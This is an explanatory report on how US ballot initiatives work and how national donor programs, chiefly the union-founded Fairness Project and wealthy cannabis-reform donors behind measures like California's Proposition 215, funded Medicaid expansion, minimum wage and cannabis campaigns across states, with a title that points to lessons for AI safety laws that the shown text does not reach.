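# How donor-funded ballot programs spread Medicaid expansion, minimum wage increases and legal cannabis across US states, and what AI safety measures could borrow

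## Ballot initiatives and the three policies

A ballot initiative is a proposed law or constitutional amendment that citizens put to a public vote by collecting signatures. About half of US states allow initiatives, but the federal government has no equivalent, so campaigns have to work state by state. Since the 1990s, a few national groups and wealthy donors have run similar measures in many states, first to legalize cannabis and later to raise minimum wages and expand Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Whether the same approach would suit supporters of AI safety laws depends on how those earlier campaigns worked.

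### From draft to law

An initiative's sponsors write the exact text of the law, usually with a lawyer. They need to get the wording right early, because most states don't allow changes once signature collection has begun. They then file the draft with the state. The Montana Secretary of State's *Proposed 2026 Ballot Issues* sets out a typical order: the text goes to the legislature's services division, the attorney general conducts a legal review, and the sponsor may collect signatures only after hearing that the measure has passed review.

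State officials also prepare a title and a short summary, which happens just before the petition circulates, according to For the Generations' *States with citizen initiatives*. Many voters read little else of the measure, so sponsors and opponents often go to court over a few words in either.

To qualify for the ballot, a campaign must collect and submit enough valid signatures, and the difficulty varies widely by state. *What are ballot measures*, a guide from the Ballot Initiative Strategy Center, a progressive group that supports such campaigns, gives a 2026 range from 15,582 signatures for a statute in North Dakota to 880,062 for a constitutional amendment in Florida. States usually set the number as a share of registered voters or of the votes cast in the previous election, and some add a geographic requirement. Nebraska requires signatures from 7% of registered voters for a statute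 and 10% for an amendment, and both must include 5% of the voters in each of 38 of the state's 93 counties, according to Ballotpedia's *2026 ballot measure count surpasses 153-measure even-year average* (2026).

Some signatures are always invalid, so campaigns collect extra. Washington requires 308,911 signatures for an initiative, and its Secretary of State advises sponsors to submit at least 390,000, about a quarter more. Volunteers can collect them, but most campaigns in large states hire canvassers, which can cost millions of dollars before any advertising begins.

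County officials in California check the signatures, and an initiative with enough of them qualifies on the 131st day before the general election unless its sponsors withdraw it first, according to the California Secretary of State. Until that day, sponsors can offer to drop the measure in return for a bill. Other states, including Maine, Massachusetts and Michigan, involve the legislature more formally by using an indirect process for initiated statutes. Lawmakers receive the proposal after the signatures are submitted and may enact it themselves. If they refuse or pass an alternative, the voters decide.

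The election campaign that follows has no candidate. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1981 that governments may not cap contributions to committees that campaign only on ballot measures, so a single donor or organization can pay for nearly all of one side's campaign. But most states limit contributions to candidates for state office.

A measure that wins becomes law, but seldom immediately. It may specify its effective date, and a state agency may have much to do before then. To expand Medicaid, for example, a state has to submit a plan to the federal government, find its share of the money and enroll people. Idaho's voters approved expansion in November 2018, and coverage began on January 1, 2020, according to the Commonwealth Fund, a health policy foundation. Officials who opposed a measure can delay implementation or try to undo the result, and in several states they did.

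### Types of measure

How easily legislators can undo a ballot initiative depends on the kind of law voters passed. An initiated statute is an ordinary law, and many legislatures can amend or repeal it like any other; in Utah a simple majority is enough. A legislature cannot reverse an initiated constitutional amendment without another public vote. However, an amendment requires more signatures than a statute (over 40% more in Nebraska) and sometimes must meet a higher vote threshold.

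Not every sponsor can choose between a statute and a constitutional amendment. The Ballot Initiative Strategy Center counts 21 states that allow initiated statutes and 17 that allow initiated amendments; 15 states allow both. Idaho, Maine and Utah allow only statutes, while Florida allows only amendments.

Legislatures put most questions on American ballots, often because a change to the state constitution needs voters' approval. These are called referred measures. Ballotpedia's *2026 ballot measures* (2025) gives an average of 161 statewide measures per even-numbered year from 2010 to 2024, with 108 referred by legislatures and 53 brought by citizens. The citizens' share includes a few veto referendums, in which signatures force a public vote on whether to keep or repeal a law the legislature has enacted.

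A measure normally passes with a simple majority of the votes cast on it. Florida requires a 60% supermajority for constitutional amendments, so a proposal there can get 59% of the vote and still fail. In Wyoming, an initiative needs a majority of everyone who voted in the election, so leaving the question blank has the same effect as voting no.

Legislatures have been trying to spread such rules. According to Ballotpedia's *At least eight ballot measures in 2026 will address state initiative* (2026), lawmakers in North Dakota and South Dakota asked voters to require 60% approval for constitutional amendments, and Utah's asked for the same threshold for initiatives that raise taxes. Missouri's legislature went further and proposed requiring initiated amendments to win in every congressional district. Voters rejected that proposal in August 2026, with 80% opposed. Opponents reported more than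 $10.6 million in contributions, and supporters reported about $850,000.

### How many states have the initiative

Published counts of states that allow ballot initiatives range from 23 to 26, mostly because they use different criteria. Ballotpedia's *How many states permit initiatives* counts 26 states with an initiative, a veto referendum or both. Maryland and New Mexico have only the veto referendum. Excluding them leaves 24, the number of states that allow citizen-initiated statutes or amendments according to New America's *A Case for Responsibly Expanding Citizen-Led Policymaking in the United States*.

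The last state in dispute is Mississippi, which has an initiative process that nobody can use. Its constitution requires signatures from five congressional districts, the state has had only four since the reapportionment of 2001, and in 2021 its supreme court held that sponsors therefore cannot meet the requirement. Leaving Mississippi out gives 23, plus Washington, D.C., the count in the Fairness Project's *Ballot Measures FAQ*. (The Fairness Project is a union-founded group that works only on ballot measures.)

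Even the count of 23 states overstates how many let citizens pass policies by initiative. Illinois is included, but its citizens may propose amendments only on the structure and procedures of the legislature, so they could not use an initiative to pass a wage or cannabis law.

### The three policies

The federal government and the states share the cost of Medicaid, and each state runs its own version under federal rules. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 extended the program to adults with incomes up to 138% of the federal poverty level, which in 2020 meant about $17,000 a year for a single person. Congress required states to expand, and a state that refused risked losing all of its federal Medicaid money, including the money for people already in the program. In 2012, the Supreme Court held in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* that a threat of that size was coercive,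 and ruled that states that refused could lose only the new money for expansion. This left the decision to each state, and many states controlled by Republicans chose not to expand.

Medicaid expansion offered states good financial terms. The federal match, the share of the cost that the federal government pays, is at least 90% for people who gain coverage through the expansion, so a campaign could truthfully tell voters that most of the money would come from outside the state. The match is lower for other enrollees, sometimes much lower. When Utah temporarily covered only people below the poverty line, it had to pay 32% of their costs, compared with 10% under full expansion. The Commonwealth Fund pointed to an analysis in which a state's net cost was often below 10%, because expansion saved money elsewhere in the budget.

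Minimum wage law is simpler. The federal minimum has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and states may set a higher one, as roughly 30 have. A typical initiative raises the rate in steps over a few years and then ties it to inflation, and some add other benefits. In November 2024, voters in Alaska and Missouri, both Republican-leaning, approved increases to $15 along with paid sick leave, NPR Illinois (2024) reported. Alaska's rate was to reach that level by July 2027, up from $11.73, and Missouri's by January 2026, up from $12.30. Both states were already well above the federal minimum, so the debate was over how much further to raise the rate.

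Cannabis initiatives are either medical or adult-use. Medical laws allow people to use cannabis on a doctor's recommendation. Adult-use laws, often called recreational, allow any adult to buy it, generally from licensed shops. Neither can change federal law, which has prohibited cannabis since 1970. But a state can repeal its own penalties and license sellers, and this changes a lot in practice because state and local police make the great majority of drug arrests.

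For half a century, Congress and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) kept cannabis in Schedule I, the strictest class of controlled drugs, reserved for those with no accepted medical use. In April 2026, the Justice Department moved cannabis under a state medical license and cannabis medicines approved by the Food and Drug Administration to the less restrictive Schedule III. All other cannabis, including adult-use cannabis, stayed in Schedule I, according to the law firm Taft's *DEA Reschedules FDA-Approved and State-Licensed Medical Marijuana to Schedule III*.

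Neither part of this is settled. In their *Petition for Review* (2026), Nebraska, Indiana and Louisiana asked a federal appeals court to review the April order. The government also held hearings over the summer on moving all cannabis to Schedule III, which the Biden administration had recommended in 2023. NORML, which has lobbied for cannabis reform since 1970, recounts the case in *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026). By November 6 the parties had filed their final briefs, but the judge had not yet issued a recommendation, according to Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026). For now, a licensed shop that sells to patients has a much more secure position under federal law than an adult-use shop, which commits a federal crime with every sale.

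### Campaigns and programs

A ballot program is a national effort that runs or funds similar measures in several states over several elections, reusing its money, staff and methods. In an ordinary initiative campaign, a committee forms in one state, hires a lawyer, a pollster and a signature company, fights one election and closes, and its staff leave with what they learned. A program can use a draft that survived a court challenge in the next state, or drop an argument that failed in the last one. The Fairness Project says it provides funding and technical assistance to local coalitions, and it claims more than 30 wins since its founding in 2016. In cannabis, a handful of rich donors and the organizations they supported played a comparable role from the 1990s on.

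Medicaid expansion, higher minimum wages and legal cannabis suited ballot initiatives because each had more support among voters than among legislators. In a December 2016 poll by Boise State University, nearly 71% of Idahoans wanted their legislature to provide access to health care for low-income residents without affordable coverage, and the legislature had not expanded Medicaid. (The question did not mention Medicaid expansion, and people support a goal more readily than a program with a cost.) The Commonwealth Fund observed that states often turn to the ballot when the legislature and the governor oppose expansion. An initiative is worth its considerable expense mainly when most voters want a policy that elected officials oppose, because a bill is cheaper if legislators support the policy and the initiative loses if most voters are against it.

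A single state could also adopt any of the three policies without waiting for its neighbors or Congress, though some depended more on the federal government than others. A state can raise its minimum wage without anyone's permission. Expanding Medicaid requires federal money and federal approval of the state's plan, but federal law promised both to any state that met the conditions. Legalizing cannabis conflicted with federal law and depended on the federal government's willingness to leave state-licensed businesses mostly alone. In all three cases, a win in one state gave its residents something they could use even if no other state followed.

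These programs work through ballot measures, which Americans use heavily. In November 2024, voters in 41 states decided 146 statewide measures, 54 of them initiatives (Miller and Nazarali, 2024, *Overview of Statewide Ballot Measures*). By late August, states had certified 157 measures for the 2026 elections. Legislatures had referred 111 of these, so at most 46 came from citizens. Another ten citizen measures were awaiting signature checks or court rulings.

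At least eight of the 2026 measures concerned the initiative process itself, and seven of those would restrict it, the most in any year since 2000. Idaho's measure would bar citizens from legalizing cannabis by initiative. Voters approved fewer than half of such restrictions between 2000 and August 2026, passing 17 of the 39 that reached statewide ballots.

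## The Fairness Project: a union-founded group that works only on ballot measures

SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West (SEIU-UHW), a California health care union, founded the Fairness Project in 2015 with $5 million. The group is a 501(c)(4), a US tax category for nonprofits that may campaign on ballot measures and generally don't have to name their donors publicly. It helped in all seven states that have expanded Medicaid by initiative.

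### Why a California union paid for measures elsewhere

Dave Regan, the union's president, proposed in 2014 to raise wages through initiatives in every state that allows them. He argued mainly on cost, saying that with $25 million, supporters could put before half the country a question that legislatures would never pass. He called this "the best value in American politics." *The big 2016 minimum wage push just got a powerful new ally*, a Washington Post story on the launch reprinted by the Center for Popular Democracy, also explains that wages were a safe place to start because campaigns had lost only two of the 20 minimum wage measures they had tried in 16 states since 1996.

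Regan also hoped to improve unions' reputation. He said most public discussion of them was negative and that winning raises for tens of millions of people would show what they could do. SEIU-UHW still presents its support this way, writing that health care justice "doesn't stop at the California border." Local News Matters takes a less generous view, describing Regan as known for using initiatives to needle corporate adversaries and seek new members. But a higher minimum wage in Maine or Arkansas brings no members to a California union, so recruitment explains little of this spending.

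Other wage campaigners stayed out at first. SEIU's national headquarters, which was running its own campaign for a $15 wage, had not contributed by the launch, and Regan had a poor relationship with its president. Nick Hanauer, a Seattle billionaire who had helped pay for that city's $15 law, thought "fairness" was the wrong message and voters would respond better to talk of economic growth. Regan said the Fairness Project's focus groups had liked the message. Hanauer gave $1 million directly to Washington's 2016 wage initiative, more than three times what the Fairness Project had given by that September.

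*SEIU, Dr. Bronner's Behind Major Donor To Washington Minimum Wage Measure* (Jenkins, 2016) reports that Ryan Johnson, the group's first executive director, confirmed the union's $5 million grant. The group can't have received all of it at once. According to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *The Fairness Project*, its revenue was $2.2 million in 2015 and $2.9 million in 2016, including $250,000 in 2016 from Dr. Bronner's, a soap company. That leaves at most $4.8 million from the union in the first two years. Hellmann (2018) reported in The Hill that the union was still the group's primary funder.

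### From wages to redistricting

The group started with wage campaigns in California, Maine and Washington, D.C. Two never reached a vote. California's legislature enacted a $15 minimum after the campaign collected enough signatures to qualify for the ballot, and D.C.'s mayor signed a $15 law in June 2016. That November, voters in Arizona, Colorado, Maine and Washington state approved the wage initiatives the group supported. Ballotpedia's *The Fairness Project* lists the group's contributions, which ranged from $323,000 in Maine to just over $1 million in Colorado.

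It turned to Medicaid in 2017, again in Maine, where Governor Paul LePage had vetoed expansion five times. Between June and October it gave the local campaign $728,000, mostly for polling, campaign workers and advertising. The initiative won by 18 points, and advocates in Republican-led states began calling the group asking for help, according to Hellmann. A year later it was supporting Medicaid campaigns in Idaho, Montana, Nebraska and Utah. The only one that lost was Montana's, which would have paid for expansion with a higher tobacco tax.

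The 2016 wage initiatives in Arizona and Washington included paid sick leave, and the group later backed separate leave measures, including Colorado's 2020 measure for 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. It also supported limits on payday loans and a 2022 Arizona measure to cap interest on medical debt. Like its original subject, these issues all concerned the household budgets of people with modest incomes.

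The group made a larger change after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in June 2022, when it supported abortion rights measures in Michigan and Vermont, then in Ohio in 2023 and several states in 2024. It contributed more than $30 million to abortion campaigns in that two-year cycle, according to the Fairness Project's *Ballot Measures Ushered in Massive Wins for Abortion Rights and Working Families*. It had spent about $33 million on all its work from 2015 through 2021.

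Meanwhile, the Fairness Project had begun defending the initiative process. In October 2021 it announced a $5 million campaign of lawsuits, lobbying and election spending against new restrictions. It sometimes spent more on this defense than on campaigns to pass policies. In South Dakota in 2022, it gave $385,191 to defeat a proposal to require 60% of the vote for certain measures on taxes and spending, and $260,563 to support the Medicaid expansion that voters approved five months later. In Arkansas, it spent $655,141 fighting a similar rule, compared with the $100,000 it had given to the state's 2018 minimum wage initiative.

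By 2026, most of the Fairness Project's campaigns were about how states make decisions. *Our Campaigns* lists current campaigns for free school meals in North Dakota and abortion rights in Missouri and Virginia, but the rest concern redistricting, courts, a constitutional convention and the ballot process. In November, voters in Missouri and Montana approved constitutional protections for ballot initiatives by margins of 20 and 30 percentage points (Sabino, 2026, *Voters Are Siding with Direct Democracy in Seven States*).

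The group was less successful on redistricting. In January it backed a Virginia amendment that could have given Democrats four more of the state's 11 seats in Congress. Davis Vanguard's *Fairness Project Condemns Virginia Supreme Court Decision Striking Down Voter-Approved Redistricting Amendment* (2026) reports that voters approved it by 52% to 48% in April, before the state Supreme Court struck it down. The campaign also fit poorly with the group's usual method. Kelly Hall, then its executive director, told NPR in 2023 that wins in conservative states depend on voters who separate an issue from their party identity. Voters can't easily do that with an amendment that would help one party win seats.

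### What a state campaign receives

The Fairness Project usually joins before a measure qualifies for the ballot. It surveys voters to see whether the idea has enough support, checks that the draft can survive a legal challenge, and helps organize signature collection. Later it tests which arguments persuade the most voters. Missouri Jobs with Justice, a labor group, asked for this kind of help in 2017, after state lawmakers overruled higher minimum wages in Kansas City and St. Louis. Its political director told NPR that the Fairness Project was "a particular expert on this tactic."

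Early money matters because donors often wait until a campaign looks likely to win, and by then it may have missed the signature deadline. Johnson compared the group to a venture fund because it would pay to start campaigns and make them credible to other donors. In an interview quoted by Nonprofit Quarterly (2020), Jonathan Schleifer, who succeeded him in late 2016, described "early risky investments" in research, coalition building and signature collection. In 2023, for example, the group gave $2.6 million to Arizona's abortion rights campaign, a year before the vote.

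In 2023 the Fairness Project itself spent $635,058 on polling, $400,000 on signature collection, $255,653 on modeling and $197,317 on legal fees, according to its tax filing on Intellispect, a site that compiles nonprofit filings. The modeling uses data about individual voters to predict who supports a measure and who might be persuaded. The group also granted $6.62 million to six campaigns, about 62% of its spending that year. One organization can get more use out of a pollster or a data model than six campaigns that each start from nothing, but these figures don't show how much money that saves.

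The Fairness Project also lends staff to campaigns. A leader of the Ohio Organizing Collaborative credited it with providing policy expertise, staffing, polling and day-to-day strategy for Cleveland's 2021 police oversight campaign. The Fairness Project says its regional campaign directors each work with several state coalitions, and that one has worked on 11 measures, including abortion rights in Michigan and Medicaid expansion in South Dakota.

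These people also carry lessons between states, which most initiative campaigns fail to do. According to Campaigns & Elections' *Labor Backs 'Venture Fund' for Initiative Races*, staff and consultants seldom hold a proper review after the election, and their records usually end up in the shredder. Medicaid campaigns learned from earlier ones. After Maine's governor refused to carry out expansion and Utah's expansion was altered, the campaigns in Oklahoma and Missouri proposed constitutional amendments, though this required about 60,000 more signatures in Missouri.

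This work is different from running a campaign. State sponsors file the text, and a local committee reports the contributions, hires a manager and answers to the coalition behind the campaign. "We're not running these campaigns," Johnson said in 2015, when the group had two employees and no organizers in the states. He added that anyone who wanted to arrange paid mail in Maine should talk to the campaign there.

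The line has since become less clear. By August 2025 the group's website stated that "we participate in every major decision," and also listed budgeting, managing vendors and developing messages as part of its work. The Fairness Project's *Our Campaigns* claims that the group "led" the 2018 Medicaid campaigns in Utah and Nebraska, while describing its role in most other states as working with local partners. The group has an obvious reason to exaggerate its role on fundraising pages, but a group that provides nearly all of a campaign's money can probably get its way on most questions, whatever its formal role.

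### How much of the money it provides

The group's share of campaign funds varies enormously:

| Campaign | Fairness Project's contribution | Campaign total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah Medicaid expansion, 2018 | $3.5 million | $3.8 million | 92% |
| Nebraska Medicaid expansion, 2018 | $1.69 million | $2.86 million | 59% |
| Maine Medicaid expansion, 2017 | $1 million | $2.67 million | 37% |
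| Washington minimum wage, 2016 (through September) | $300,000 | $3.5 million | 9% |
| Missouri Medicaid expansion, 2020 | $378,000 | $10.1 million | 4% |
| Arkansas minimum wage, 2018 | $100,000 | – | – |
| Arizona abortion rights, 2024 | $4.17 million | – | – |

The figures for Utah, Nebraska and Maine and the total for Missouri come from Nonprofit Quarterly, and the Washington figures come from Jenkins. The contributions in Missouri and Arkansas come from Ballotpedia, and those in Arizona come from InfluenceWatch's *The Fairness Project (TFP)*. Neither source gives a total for Arkansas or Arizona. Ballotpedia puts Nebraska's total slightly higher, at $2.97 million, which would reduce the group's share to 57%.

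The variation depends mainly on whether anyone else in the state has money and a reason to spend it. Medicaid expansion helps hospitals because fewer of their patients arrive without insurance. Missouri's hospital association gave about $2.2 million, and Centene, an insurer that ran one of the state's Medicaid plans, gave $250,000, according to Healthcare Dive. Schleifer also reported strong support from hospitals in Oklahoma and Idaho. In Idaho, the Fairness Project itself contributed only a little over $62,000.

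In Utah, by contrast, the hospital association had reportedly opposed expansion in 2012, although it maintained that it supported a version using private insurance. National hospital chains and associations had not contributed to any of the Medicaid initiatives by August 2020. So the Fairness Project paid for nearly all of Utah's campaign, spending less than half of what Missouri's campaign cost.

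Wage campaigns have other potential donors, mainly unions. Washington's 2016 initiative received $500,000 from SEIU's state council and $655,000 from two branches of the United Food and Commercial Workers, on top of Hanauer's $1 million. Abortion campaigns attract even more money. Michigan's 2022 campaign cost about $40 million, more than nine times the Fairness Project's revenue that year.

The group can have a large influence even when its share of a campaign's funding is small. If seed money works as Johnson intended, early grants attract larger donors and the group's share falls as the campaign grows. The totals in the table don't show whether this happened or whether the group made a minor, late contribution to a campaign that would have succeeded anyway. NPR found that the group was rarely the largest donor to the campaigns it supported, but it was the largest in at least three of its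 first five Medicaid campaigns, which established the method.

### Where its own money comes from

Contributions provided 99.5% of the group's revenue in 2024. As a 501(c)(4), it must disclose how much it raises and spends, but not who its donors are. State campaign finance reports usually reveal little about them. In 2016, Washington's disclosure website showed that the Fairness Project had given $300,000 to the wage campaign, but not where that money came from. State law required nonprofits to name donors only if they had raised money for a specific campaign. A bill to make them disclose their ten largest donors died in the state Senate that year.

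Some donors can still be traced, because other nonprofits have to list the grants they make. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles advocacy groups, found 2020 grants of $500,000 each from the Black Progressive Action Coalition and the Family Friendly Action Fund, and $25,000 from an association of health plans. Together these made up about 16% of the Fairness Project's revenue that year. The grants it found for 2021 made up less than 6%. Cause IQ's *The Fairness Project*, also based on tax filings, lists a later $1.9 million grant from the Hopewell Fund.

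The original donors are harder to identify. The Hopewell Fund doesn't have to name its donors either, so a grant listed in its filings doesn't show whose money it was. No public filing records the gifts individuals make directly to the Fairness Project. The group reported more than 6,000 online donors in 2020, but how much they gave is unknown. The filings also don't show how much SEIU-UHW contributes now.

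The union is still formally connected to the group through Steve Trossman, who has been the group's unpaid president since 2015. InfluenceWatch lists him as the union's director of public affairs. Paid staff run the group day to day, and its board had five other members in 2024. Public records don't make clear how much influence the union has over the choice of campaigns.

The filings also show a financial risk of running ballot campaigns. In 2018, when the group had Medicaid and wage campaigns in several states, it spent $9.9 million and raised $6.4 million. It ended the year with $2.6 million in liabilities, and its net assets did not turn positive again until 2020. Ballot campaigns need most of their money before a fixed date, but donors may give later or not at all.

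### Its size and claimed wins

The group took in $33.3 million in 2024, up from $13.7 million in 2023 and $4.2 million in 2022, and spent $32.8 million. About $26.9 million of that spending went to 11 grants, according to Grantable's *The Fairness Project*. The abortion campaigns made 2024 an exceptional year, so it is a poor guide to the group's normal budget. The group ended the year with $4.3 million in assets and would need to raise the money again to repeat that spending.

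The Fairness Project's staff has not grown, with 13 people in 2020, 11 employees in 2023 and ten people on its staff page in 2026. The large increase in money went mainly to state campaigns. Hannah Ledford, who joined in 2019 and directed its campaigns, was executive director by November 2026.

In late 2024 the group claimed 39 wins in 20 states since 2016, including wins in nine of its 11 campaigns in the 2023–24 cycle. On November 4, 2026, it announced 11 more wins in eight states in a release in the Fairness Project's *News & Media*, although the release's first sentence gives the figures as eight wins in 11 states.

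The group defines success broadly. Its list of past campaigns includes city measures, defeats of proposals from legislatures, and laws that legislatures passed under pressure from an initiative. The group also describes its opposition to Arizona's Proposition 129 in 2022 as successful, although voters approved that proposition, which limits each initiative to a single subject.

### The objection to out-of-state money

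Critics object that anonymous donors are paying to change the laws of states where they may not live. InfluenceWatch argues that these donors give the Fairness Project "significant out-of-state influence on local elections," and that states such as Arizona have responded by proposing to regulate initiatives more closely. The Fairness Project's filings show that it raises money nationally and gives much of it to state campaigns, but they don't show where individual donors live.

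National funders also influence which proposals get a vote. According to a Center for Public Integrity article, Arkansas teacher Paul Spencer drafted an initiative for the 2016 ballot to reveal who pays for election advertising. Several national groups refused to help, and he gave up on that year's ballot. The article doesn't connect the Fairness Project with his case, but any group that selects a few states and issues has the same power. Local people may support every campaign it funds but would have preferred a different one.

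Supporters reply that local coalitions ask for the help and local voters make the decision. There is good evidence that coalitions ask, both in Missouri, where Jobs with Justice approached the group, and in the calls that followed Maine's vote. Adam Morfeld, a Nebraska state senator, called the partnership "the reason 90,000 more Nebraskans have health care." This is weaker evidence because his praise, like most such testimonials, appears on the group's website. Local voters did make the decision in Montana, where they rejected the Medicaid and tobacco tax initiative in 2018 despite more than $470,000 from the Fairness Project.

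This answers the charge that outsiders impose laws on a state, but it doesn't settle the question of donor disclosure. Voters can only accept or reject the text that sponsors give them, and knowing who paid for it might affect how they judge it. They may also hear mostly one side. In Missouri, supporters of Medicaid expansion raised $10.1 million, and opponents raised $111,834.

The group has become less open about its donors. In 2016, Johnson told Jenkins about the union's grant and said, "We're not trying to hide anything." A spokesman for Washington's wage campaign said the campaign was comfortable taking the group's money because the group was honest about who funded it. When NPR asked for a list of funders in 2023, the group's communications director declined and said that unions, foundations and individuals contributed.

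Undisclosed money can bring legal trouble as well as criticism. In November 2025, Nebraska sued the Fairness Project and several other nonprofits, alleging that they spent more than $10 million in foreign contributions on ballot campaigns between 2022 and 2024. State law bars foreign nationals from funding such campaigns. The state's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, alleged that some of the money came from Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss billionaire, and passed through other nonprofits first.

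## The donors and organizations behind cannabis legalization

A few rich donors paid for most of the early cannabis legalization initiatives, and a small circle of advisers worked on the campaigns they funded from state to state. The donors wanted different things and sometimes funded rival groups, and legalization never had a single national organization like the Fairness Project. Cannabis companies began to replace the donors around 2016, and by 2024 the companies were running the largest campaigns on their own.

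### The donors and their groups

Before the 1990s the movement had little money. NORML relied on grants of $100,000 a year from *Playboy* founder Hugh Hefner's foundation. Its director, Keith Stroup, once took a pay cut to $13,500 and lived in a room above the office. Eleven states decriminalized possession of small amounts of cannabis in the 1970s, but progress stopped when President Reagan revived the war on drugs.

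The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can Big Donors Ever Move the Needle on Controversial Causes?* (2024) dates the movement's recovery to the arrival of George Soros, a New York investor who thought treating drug use as a crime was a mistake. In 1994 he and Ethan Nadelmann, a public policy professor at Princeton, set up a drug policy research center. It grew into the Drug Policy Alliance (DPA), which became independent in 2000 and has received large grants from Soros's foundation since.

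Nadelmann recruited two more billionaires. Peter Lewis, the head of Progressive Insurance, used cannabis for pain after part of his leg was amputated. His adviser, the lawyer Graham Boyd, said that a night in a New Zealand jail for possession had "radicalized him." John Sperling, who founded the University of Phoenix, wanted users of any drug to be treated instead of punished. Nadelmann eventually persuaded Soros, Lewis and Sperling to commit $10 million each, mostly for medical cannabis advocacy.

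Nadelmann said that keeping the donors together was the most "anxiety-producing part of my job." Soros was slow to endorse full legalization. Lewis wanted to concentrate on cannabis and reduce Nadelmann's control over the movement, so he began funding the Marijuana Policy Project (MPP), which former NORML activists had started in Washington, D.C. MPP later led Colorado's successful 2012 campaign.

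Lewis died in 2013, and the next year Boyd set up New Approach PAC, a political committee that drew largely on Lewis's fortune. It gave $1.85 million to Oregon's 2014 initiative, $4.35 million to Massachusetts's in 2016 and $1.78 million to Michigan's in 2018, according to Ballotpedia's *New Approach PAC*. By the end of 2019, it had supplied 93% of the money raised by the campaigns for two 2020 initiatives in South Dakota, about the same share as the Fairness Project supplied in Utah.

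### Proposition 215

California's Proposition 215, the 1996 initiative that legalized medical cannabis, began with Dennis Peron, who ran a club in San Francisco that sold cannabis to patients. About half its members had AIDS, and Peron's partner had died of it in 1990. Activists from the club helped draft two medical cannabis bills, which the legislature passed in 1994 and 1995. Governor Pete Wilson vetoed both, so Peron proposed an initiative.

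Gardner (2019), in *Dennis Peron and the Passage of Proposition 215*, reprints a detailed and openly sympathetic account that he reported during the campaign. Peron and Dale Gieringer of California NORML wrote the first draft of the proposition in July 1995. The final text listed several conditions, including cancer and AIDS, and "any other illness for which marijuana provides relief." Many activists thought this clause would cost them the election, but Peron was the movement's undisputed leader and kept it in.

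Peron also decided how to collect signatures. Bill Panzer, a lawyer who helped draft the measure, wanted to raise money to hire a professional firm. Peron preferred to send club members to their friends with petitions and said, "Let's do it with love." The campaign needed 433,269 valid signatures by late April 1996. By late January the volunteers claimed 175,000, which Panzer thought was inflated. Peron later said he had underestimated how afraid people were to sign a petition about drugs.

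Nadelmann thought the measure could win because 60% of voters had supported the idea in a June 1995 poll. Soros agreed to pay for a professional signature drive after he read in the *New York Times* that Peron already had 200,000 valid signatures, more than the volunteers had claimed in January. Nadelmann worried that Californians would resent out-of-state donors. He was reassured in February, when George Zimmer, the Oakland resident who ran the clothing chain Men's Wearhouse, promised a loan of $105,000. The other donors then followed:

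| Donor | First payments, early 1996 | Total shortly before the election |
|---|---|---|
| George Soros | $350,000 | $550,000 |
| Peter Lewis | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| John Sperling | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| George Zimmer | $105,000 (loan) | $100,000 |
| Richard Dennis, commodities broker | – | $100,000 |
| Laurance Rockefeller, heir | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The early figures come from Gardner, and the later ones from the Los Angeles Times article *6 Wealthy Donors Aid Measure on Marijuana*, which used campaign finance reports. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, Soros, Lewis and Sperling each pledged $500,000. If so, Sperling had given the California campaign less than half of that by the final week, although he was also a driving force behind an Arizona initiative that year. The six donors gave three-quarters of the $2 million that supporters raised, and five of them lived outside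 California.

As a condition of the money, Nadelmann wanted a professional in charge, and he chose Bill Zimmerman, a campaign consultant from Santa Monica. Zimmerman formed a new committee and hired a signature-gathering company, which paid its canvassers 60 cents a signature and later $1. On April 24 he submitted about 800,000 signatures. Peron lost control of his own initiative, and by September he was under orders to refer reporters to Zimmerman's press representative. He complained of being called "a liability" to his own movement. Nadelmann concluded that next time he would "go straight to the professionals."

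Zimmerman and Nadelmann also decided to keep AIDS patients largely out of sight, although their suffering had created much of the demand for medical cannabis. The television commercials showed an oncologist, a nurse whose husband had used cannabis during his cancer, and a school principal who had recovered from breast cancer. Zimmerman said that telling AIDS patients' stories would have been right "in some sense," but "it wasn't effective political strategy."

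Opponents tried to make the election about Peron. State agents raided his club in August, and the attorney general, Dan Lungren, had him arrested a month before the vote. The sheriff who led the opposition opened debates by saying a San Francisco drug dealer had written the measure. Zimmerman answered that a legal system would make such clubs unnecessary. Proposition 215 passed with 56% of the vote.

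The professionals' money clearly got the measure onto the ballot, but their effect on the vote is harder to judge. Support stood at 60% before Zimmerman took over, and a week before the election the measure led by only 50% to 40%. Initiatives often lose support once opponents start campaigning, so the decline doesn't show that Zimmerman ran a poor campaign. Gardner credits the recovery to publicity about the raid, especially a series of *Doonesbury* comic strips that provoked Lungren into an angry press conference. When Ellen Komp of California NORML later told Zimmerman that local activists could have won with the same money, he replied that hardly anyone in the room believed that.

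### Beyond California

Three days after the election, Zimmerman and Nadelmann's organization launched medical cannabis campaigns in six other states. Campaign professionals wrote the initiatives this time. According to a participant quoted by BeyondTHC, they considered Peron's open-ended wording a political liability and replaced it with fixed lists of medical conditions and limits on the number of plants. California's voters had just approved the open-ended wording, but California was only one state and a fairly liberal one.

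By 2015, Zimmerman had managed 17 drug policy initiatives in ten states and won 13. He said in a speech that year that opponents had run television advertisements in all four of his defeats and in none of his victories. His record may owe as much to the absence of well-funded opponents as to his skill. The speech appears in a hostile report by CounterPunch (2015), also by Gardner, who argues that the expansion took money away from California just when the new law needed defending. Tod Mikuriya, a physician who had helped draft Proposition 215, asked DPA and MPP to fund a project to make police, probation officers and other officials follow the law, but neither did.

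The donors continued to give the law some support. When the Clinton administration threatened doctors who recommended cannabis, DPA hired Boyd, who sued with the American Civil Liberties Union and won. The ruling on doctors' freedom of speech helped patients in every state with a medical cannabis law, whereas Mikuriya's project would have helped only those in California.

### Proposition 64

The donors were in no hurry to return to California for full legalization. Richard Lee, a medical cannabis entrepreneur in Oakland, ignored their advice to wait for a presidential election and spent $1.5 million on Proposition 19, which lost in 2010. In February 2014, DPA and its allies put off another attempt until 2016, although polls suggested they could win. They wanted more time to raise money and build support, the Associated Press reported in The Washington Times (2014).

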